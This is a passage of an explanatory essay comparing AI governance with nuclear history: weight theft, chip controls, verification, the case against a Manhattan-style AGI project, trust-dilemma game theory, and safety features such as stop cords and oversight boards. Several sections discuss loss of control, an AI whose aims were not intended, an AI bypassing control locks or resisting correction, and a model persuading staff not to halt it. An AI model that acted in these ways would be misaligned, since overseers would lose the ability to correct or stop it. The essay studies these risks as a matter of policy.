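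Private ownership also leaves consequential decisions about releasing models to the heads of frontier labs. Gibbons likens them to the US president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. She thinks the nuclear comparison is helpful insofar as it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch.

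Her comparison is also limited because, as she notes from a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Christopher LaRoche and Ankit Panda, nothing in the nuclear world corresponds to releasing a powerful, improvable technology to the public. A launch kills people within the hour, while a released model does harm later, through users its maker has never met. Requiring a second signature makes sense for a launch, but for a model it matters more what the company tests before release and who gets access. Government control also wouldn't necessarily spread the decision among more people, since the government already lets one person launch its nuclear weapons.

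Gibbons examines command, safety and the Manhattan Project framing. She concludes that the US government needs space and time to address the threats from advanced AI. A new Manhattan Project would be poorly suited to providing them, because Groves ran the original to save time above almost everything else.

Private firms are still subject to law. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was for nuclear weapons. It makes sense to start at home, because a government can't credibly promise a rival that its companies will hold back unless it can compel them to. The Outer Space Treaty offers a precedent by making countries responsible for what their companies do in space, which Klyman and Piliero think gives governments a reason to supervise them.

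### A model can be copied

Every additional bomb needs more plutonium or enriched uranium, but another copy of an AI model needs only storage space. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, a thief could copy it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The owner would still have the original and might not notice the theft.

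A lab can make this harder by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. At one million bits per second, the same theft would take about three months. But no limit helps once a company publishes the weights, because users can then remove the safeguards cheaply with further training. Klyman and Piliero note that many models just one generation behind the best are free to download.

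Export controls have historically worked much less well on software and data than on physical goods, according to *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026). By late June 2026, foreign nationals inside and outside the United States had lost access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Cutting them off was possible because the models ran as a service and customers never held the weights, whereas nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

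Many researchers therefore want to control the chips used for training instead, because chips can be counted. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from a single Dutch manufacturer, ASML. On this view, chips could play the role in AI controls that uranium plays in nuclear controls.

The analogy between AI compute and nuclear material breaks down in several places. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites two limits acknowledged by Girish Sastry and colleagues, who developed the analogy in detail. Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect, and the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Physics also sets a minimum on how much material a bomb needs, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of capability. A legal threshold that catches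 every dangerous training run today could therefore miss some in two years. Finally, running a trained model takes far less compute than training it, so chip controls can slow a rival who wants to train a new frontier model but do little about someone who already has a copy of one.

### A bomb has no aims of its own

Unlike a nuclear weapon, which does nothing until a person or a fault sets it off, an AI system can plan and act for hours without anyone directing it. Its training may also have given it aims that its makers did not intend. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", where alignment means making an AI's aims match the intended ones. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, in a post reproduced by Smith (2026) in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety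 discussion*.

In 1945 the danger of the atomic bomb depended on who had it and what they chose to do with it. If a superintelligence has the wrong aims, the country that builds it first may lose control of it, and so may any country that steals its weights. Rivals therefore have a reason to share ways of keeping AI under control, even while they compete.

Klyman and Piliero recall that the United States shared the technology for permissive action links, which lock a warhead until someone enters a code, with the Soviet Union. Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, wants an equivalent for AI. It would be harder to design than a warhead lock because it would have to withstand attempts by a highly capable AI system to bypass it.

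In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a fission bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe used well-understood physics to calculate that this was extremely unlikely. Sceptics can point out that closer study might also ease fears about superintelligence, but nobody can yet do a comparable calculation of what goals a trained model will have. Developers can instead correct bad behaviour as they find it, which may be enough if the behaviour appears while the system is still too weak to resist correction.

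### AI has had no Hiroshima

The bombings of August 1945 showed everyone that atomic bombs were dangerous, whereas AI has not yet caused mass deaths and experts still disagree about whether it could. Smith complains that neither the sceptics nor China are scared enough. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford's security centre, CISAC, likens the danger to nuclear winter, the cooling and famine that smoke from burning cities might cause after a nuclear war. It warns that equating AI with a sudden attack could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. Harm that comes slowly and has many causes may never produce a moment that convinces everyone, which makes it harder to win support for costly restrictions.

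Warnings can have some effect without a catastrophe. On 9 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew 170 million views. Within a week, the leaders of both companies and others had made new commitments connected with a proposed slowdown, though these were company promises and fell far short of a treaty. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) presents experts' assessments of the proposal.

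Hiroshima also did less for arms control than people tend to assume. In 1946, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study that Hatz reviews, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. In the meantime, Hiroshima had shown Stalin that the bomb worked. A comparable AI disaster might frighten governments into an agreement, or it might convince them that they need to get the technology first.

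### Software is harder to inspect

Inspectors can weigh uranium, but they can't tell what a program can do by looking at the computer that runs it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It has been very successful apart from its failure in Iraq in the late 1980s, according to Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023).

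People who want an IAEA for AI often conflate two kinds of inspection. Ankit Panda and James McKeon's *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) distinguishes the IAEA's work inside countries from arms control between them, where each side checks that the other is keeping to an agreed limit. Some arms treaties allowed intrusive inspections, while the ban on nuclear tests relies on remote sensors. An AI agreement would have to specify whether inspectors were looking for secret military work at civilian data centres or checking that a rival government was complying with the agreement.

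Limits on AI may be easier to verify than the contrast between software and warheads suggests. The early American and Soviet treaties mostly counted missile silos, submarines and bombers, because satellites could see these but not warheads in storage. AI treaties could similarly count data centres. Mauricio Baker argues that inspection could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if it focuses on chips and researchers develop the methods in advance.

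*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through an example in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. Data centres and their power supplies are visible, and operators could hand over records of how they used their chips. But access that reassures one side also exposes the other's secrets. In 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not seismologists' calculations. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests. Panda and McKeon likewise think the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political.

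Daley's example also depends on how long a lead in AI would last. Both sides benefit from warning each other about large training runs if neither expects a small lead to last, but the side that is ahead has little reason to exchange warnings if the first superintelligence brings a lasting monopoly.

### The case against copying non-proliferation

Kahn and Horowitz conclude from such differences that non-proliferation is the wrong model for AI. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. They think chips don't meet that condition. Smugglers have taken advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, and restrictions give Chinese firms more reason to develop their own. Controls can delay the spread of the technology but not prevent it. And if slightly older open models are good enough for most businesses,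 criminals and armies, then restricting access to the most advanced models won't affect most of the uses that matter.

They would rather build on institutions that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. They think that pursuing an IAEA for AI, which the heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both favoured, would take effort away from these more practical options.

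Their case is persuasive for ordinary AI, which no cartel could contain, but weaker for the most capable systems. Aviation standards spread because airlines and governments all want flying to be safe, but standards won't stop a government or a criminal who wants a dangerous capability. Delaying the spread of such a capability by a few years could also be very valuable if the dangerous period is short. Nuclear controls didn't stop the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan from selling centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, yet there are still only nine nuclear powers. Kahn and Horowitz also wrote in 2025 that AI is "not a weapon at all", which is harder to defend now that a model can break into a hardened network by itself.

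Klyman and Piliero suggest limiting what countries do with AI as well as what they own. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed to warn each other of dangerous manoeuvres, without giving up any ships. Governments could give similar notice of serious AI incidents or large training runs.

### What 43 studies take from the comparison

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed work that uses nuclear history to draw lessons for AI governance. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language studies, then checked the references of the studies she found. She included studies that focused on AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions, and left out those that barely engaged with a nuclear case or made no recommendations. This left 43 studies, which she sorted by the problem they addressed,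 from the early control of a new technology to domestic safety rules.

Hatz found that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, which some strategists have adapted into a threat to sabotage a rival's AI project. It also supplies warnings. Toby Ord, for example, infers from Soviet spying that a leading lab could not rely on secrecy to give it time for safety work at the end, because rivals would be close behind. Finally, the comparison makes bold options easier to discuss, as the Baruch Plan does by making an international monopoly over computing resources at least thinkable.

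Hatz's method can't show how often the comparison misleads people, because she included only studies with both a nuclear case and recommendations for AI, whose authors had already found the history useful. She also records how they used it, and most of their advice remains untested. The studies have shifted from the scientists of the 1940s towards the treaties and inspectors of later decades, and Hatz suggests that AI may be changing too quickly for researchers to settle on the right period to compare it with.

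## Would a Manhattan-style government project make AGI safer?

Even if superintelligence turns out to matter as much as the atomic bomb did, a government might still be wrong to try to protect its citizens by building it first in a secret, centralized project like the Manhattan Project. Defenders of such a project think it would keep the technology from being stolen and hold a lead long enough to make the AI safe. Critics think it would create much of the danger it is meant to prevent.

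### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing is self-defeating. It takes two assumptions from people who favour a race, such as Aschenbrenner. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The other is that governments understand this and care above all about survival. The paper examines what would follow if both were true, without defending either.

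A country with that much power could defeat China's nuclear deterrent, so the Chinese government would see an American project as a threat to its existence. China would then have reason to attack the data centres before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons China might not attack. It might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing, so the United States doesn't need to race. The project might stay secret, but it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. Or China might expect to win, in which case the race is close and the United States has no time to spare for safety.

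If the project survives, its builders might lose control of the AI they build. A lead is decisive only if AI improves too quickly for anyone to catch up or interfere. Such rapid improvement also leaves the least time for testing, and methods that control one generation of AI may fail on the next.

Success would be dangerous too. An AI that can defeat China's armed forces can also defeat opponents at home, so the few people directing it could stage a coup and end the democracy the project was meant to defend.

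The weakest step is the assumption that a frightened government would attack. A government can be alarmed enough to pay for its own AI programme but not enough to bomb a nuclear power. The other two dangers don't depend on what China does, and they are harder to answer.

### A trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China face a trust dilemma. Because racing is dangerous even for the winner, each would rather hold back if it believed the other would too. People often describe an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The numbers below illustrate the trust dilemma, with the American payoff first.

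| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the chance that China shows restraint. Restraint is worth 4p to the United States on average, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Restraint is better when 4p is greater than 1 + 2p, or when p is above one half. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable outcomes.

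The result depends heavily on the payoffs. If racing alone is worth x, restraint is the better choice only when p exceeds 1/(5 − x). Raising x from 3 to 3.5 raises the required trust from one-half to two-thirds. If x is above 4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and the United States should race even if it is certain that China won't. A president who is confident of controlling superintelligence and wants to dominate China might well value racing alone that highly.

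Katzke and Futerman's own illustrative numbers favor restraint much more. They assign a payoff of 10 to each side if both hold back and only 2 to a side that races alone, so a one-in-nine chance of Chinese restraint is enough to justify American restraint. But they also describe a United States that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it otherwise, which would be just as bad. That government would build superintelligence unless it were more than 90 percent sure that China would not. The example leaves out war and domestic tyranny, but it shows how much the decision depends on what leaders believe about the danger.

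The result can also fail if verification is poor. Suppose Washington puts the chance of Chinese restraint at 40 percent, and inspectors then look for a secret project and find nothing. If they would catch such a project three times out of four, Washington's estimate should rise to about 73 percent, and restraint looks better. If they would catch only one in five, it should rise to about 45 percent, and racing still looks better. Inspection can therefore be imperfect, as Katzke and Futerman say, as long as it would catch a secret project often enough to make restraint the better choice.

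They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres. This seems optimistic, since a frontier lab can use the same chips, and often the same model, to serve customers and to speed up its research on the next system.

### Would rivals attack?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to try sabotage before war. They picture an American Manhattan Project as a desert compound that satellites could easily watch, and doubt that China would wait for it to succeed. Chinese hackers or insiders could quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, China could openly attack the cooling systems and power plants, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. A buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build, and its staff could still betray the project.

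They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. No country bids for dominance, because each expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. To keep the standoff from turning into war, they want governments to spell out how they would respond to each kind of attack, build data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them.

The threat of sabotage deters only if rivals can see the project they are threatening. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that security would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists stealing a model, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage its makers. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of the current course of AI development. Governments would also have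 to agree on when ordinary progress becomes a bid for dominance, and AI has no equivalent of a nuclear test to mark that point.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) question whether a state would start a preventive war to stop a rival's AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not work, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over a rival's apparently harmless computing. They think an attack would become more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. War could also start for other reasons. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis over Taiwan expecting to win.

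Besides war, their October paper warns that the United States could lose the race it had provoked and that humanity could lose control of AI altogether. They also question Aschenbrenner's hope that the leading country could use part of its lead to work on safety. That would require a willing administration, and they see little sign that the present one is willing.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who defend a national effort in *America's Superintelligence Project*, answer that private labs face the same threat. A company close to superintelligence would alarm China as much as a government project would, and would be easier to steal from. This is a good reply to the view that leaving AI to companies avoids the problem. But the Harrises also want their project to disrupt Chinese AI work from the first day, and admit this could escalate the conflict.

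### Is there a race?

Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, but Germany's leaders decided against a crash programme in June 1942, three months before Groves took command. Einstein later called signing the letter to Roosevelt the one great mistake of his life, though he thought the danger of a German bomb gave him some excuse.

Americans made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when secret estimates projected that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by about 1960. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, worked seventy-hour weeks on this supposed missile gap. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet number at four, when the United States had about forty. Ellsberg came to believe that he and his colleagues had worked against a threat that did not exist and had made the real danger of nuclear war worse.

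Critics who fear a repeat advise AI experts to demand evidence that a rival is racing before calling for a crash programme. They also advise experts to be wary when officials say the evidence is too secret to share, since the 1961 estimate was classified above top secret and the myth persisted afterwards. They add that a government can't build AGI without these experts, which gives the experts influence they can lose by signing up too readily.

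This advice is sound, but the history doesn't show that most races are imaginary. American officials underestimated the Soviet program, which produced its first bomb years earlier than they expected. And physicists in 1939 couldn't have known what Germany would decide in 1942, so waiting for proof might have been disastrous.

The evidence on whether China is racing to superintelligence is mixed. Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign that it is, and note that much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies with an interest in it. The Harrises cite reports that the AI company DeepSeek has asked some staff to hand in their passports, and a Chinese investment of a trillion yuan in AI, worth about $275 billion in local purchasing power. But the trillion yuan is a five-year Bank of China financing plan for the AI industry, so it is evidence of state support for AI rather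 than of a crash programme for superintelligence.

### How long would a lead last?

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead partly so that it can slow down near the end of the race and make its AI safe. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) doubts that secrecy could protect such a lead.

The American lead lasted four years after the Trinity test, even though Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed designs to the Soviet Union. The Soviets still had to find uranium and build reactors, which spies could not supply. A rival that stole a model's weights would need only enough chips to run them. If a project planned to use a year's lead for safety work but lost the weights in the first month, it would have no lead for the remaining eleven months.

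Government control did not make the wartime project secure. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that counterintelligence was split among several agencies and that leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about stopping spies. It also finds that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without espionage, so better security would have caused only a limited delay.

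The Harrises agree about the leaks and treat them as the main reason to act. Until the labs are secure, they write, "there is no lead for us to lose". After interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and former intelligence officers, they recommend securing AI research before speeding it up. The project would need new data centres in remote places, carefully vetted staff and parts that Chinese factories could not have tampered with.

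This is the right order, but it is slow. The Harrises concede that moving the supply chain to the United States would take years and that nobody can add adequate security to an existing data centre. If superintelligence arrives before the end of the decade, a project that began next year might have to choose between finishing its defences and staying ahead. Strict vetting could also exclude some of the people the project needs, because many leading researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals.

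### International control in 1946

After the war, American officials seriously considered giving up the race. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked a panel led by David Lilienthal for a plan, and Oppenheimer shaped much of the panel's thinking. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946 concluded that inspectors alone couldn't stop countries from turning nuclear power programmes into weapons programmes. It proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that made bomb material, leaving only safer work to individual countries. The authority would spread its plants around the world, so that if a government seized the ones on its territory, other countries would know long before it had a bomb.

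President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the United Nations. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. Under his plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to ban the bombs first and set up controls later, so each government was asking the other to take the first risk.

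A better sequence might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and probably wanted a bomb whatever Washington did. If so, he was not in a trust dilemma, and no inspection system would have persuaded him to hold back.

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied these negotiations in 2021 for their lessons about powerful technologies. They conclude that a sufficiently dangerous technology can win wide support for radical international control, but that the support may be tenuous and cynical. They also think secrecy may do harm, and that technical experts need political skill to influence the result.

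Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win the lead first and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for restraint. The failure of US negotiations in 1946 is a problem for this plan, because the United States had a nuclear monopoly at the time. He could answer that it had only a handful of bombs, far short of a decisive strategic advantage. But the more decisive the expected advantage, the more reason China has to stop the United States from getting it.

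### Public trust and power at home

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, think a secret military project would make Americans distrust AI. Chessen is a former diplomat, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They compare AI to nuclear power, which they say lost public support because people associated it with the bomb, even though it caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years. (High costs and the accident at Three Mile Island also hurt the industry.) Chessen and Martell also say secrecy would put power over AGI in very few hands, while democracy depends on spreading power out.

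Chessen and Martell prefer the Apollo programme as a model. At its peak, Apollo cost about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project, but it was public and run by civilians. An Apollo-style programme for AGI would fund safety research, education, energy and help for small businesses to adopt AI. They believe AGI will be a general-purpose technology, not a "wonder weapon", so using it widely will matter more than getting it first.

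If they are right, a secret project would hold the country back. But if superintelligence does give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, an open programme could hand that advantage to a rival. Apollo could be open partly because rivals could not download a Saturn V rocket as they could an AI model.

The Harrises share the worry about power, but argue that it applies to a private lab as well. They want several people to approve major decisions and overseers to talk directly to researchers instead of relying on managers. These checks must be in place before anyone needs them, although they would slow the project down. They also argue that an American project would have more checks than a Chinese one, which Xi Jinping would control. That is a reason to prefer an American project to a Chinese one, but not to an agreement under which neither country builds superintelligence.

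### Designing a safer project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether a government should centralise AGI development, but asks how to reduce the risks if one does. Under her design, technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability on a specified list. The design borrows from CRITIC, an American system for sending urgent intelligence to the White House, which cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to under one hour in its first year.

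Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to halt it. A designated colleague would carry out the order and would have no contact with the model, so the model could not talk them out of it. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. An independent board would vote at set points, such as before training begins or before staff use the model for research. The team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is acceptably safe, and approval would require more than a simple majority of the board.

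The wartime project had little of this. In July 1945, about 70 scientists signed Szilárd's petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering surrender terms, but it never reached Truman.

A single government project could impose the same strict limits on all the work under its control, though not on China. This would be an advantage over separate companies, which fear that adopting such limits would make them lose to a less careful competitor. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone could yet write a complete safety case for a much more advanced model, so she expects pauses to be necessary. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere before the Trinity test. A board under pressure from a race might accept a far higher chance of losing control of superintelligence. Hastings-Woodhouse's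 design therefore also includes a team to develop ways of verifying an international agreement.

### From a national project to a halt

Barnett and Scher list seven ways a national project could fail. China could overtake it, or terrorists could get hold of its technology. It could start a war, run into technical limits or lose control of its AI. Its AI might not deliver a decisive advantage, for example because nuclear deterrence still works, or the people in charge could abuse their power. Even if the project had an independent 90 percent chance of avoiding each failure, its chance of avoiding all seven would be less than half. In practice the failures are linked, since a long lead would make several of them less likely.

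Barnett and Scher also rate the danger of four possible courses. Bad lock-in means that harmful values or a harmful regime become permanent.

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private labs with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rivals threaten sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
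| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These ratings are their own judgements, and people less worried about losing control would give different ones. They think that moving from private labs to a national project would keep AI from terrorists but increase the danger of war and tyranny, and that the risk of losing control would remain high. They prefer to build the means to stop frontier AI development everywhere, and then to stop until researchers can show that it is safe to continue. They admit that a halt would be hard to arrange and might last for decades.

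A national project could still help bring about a halt. It would leave fewer developers to stop, and guarded weights and tracked chips would make a ban easier to enforce. Barnett and Scher suggest that the project could reassign its staff to verification if it found its original plan too dangerous. The Harrises also want the project to be able to stop if its researchers can't control what they are building.

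Someone would have to decide in advance what evidence would be enough to stop the project, then act on it while rivals might still be working. The leaders might also have to give up the power the project had brought them. The Manhattan Project continued after its original purpose lapsed in 1944.
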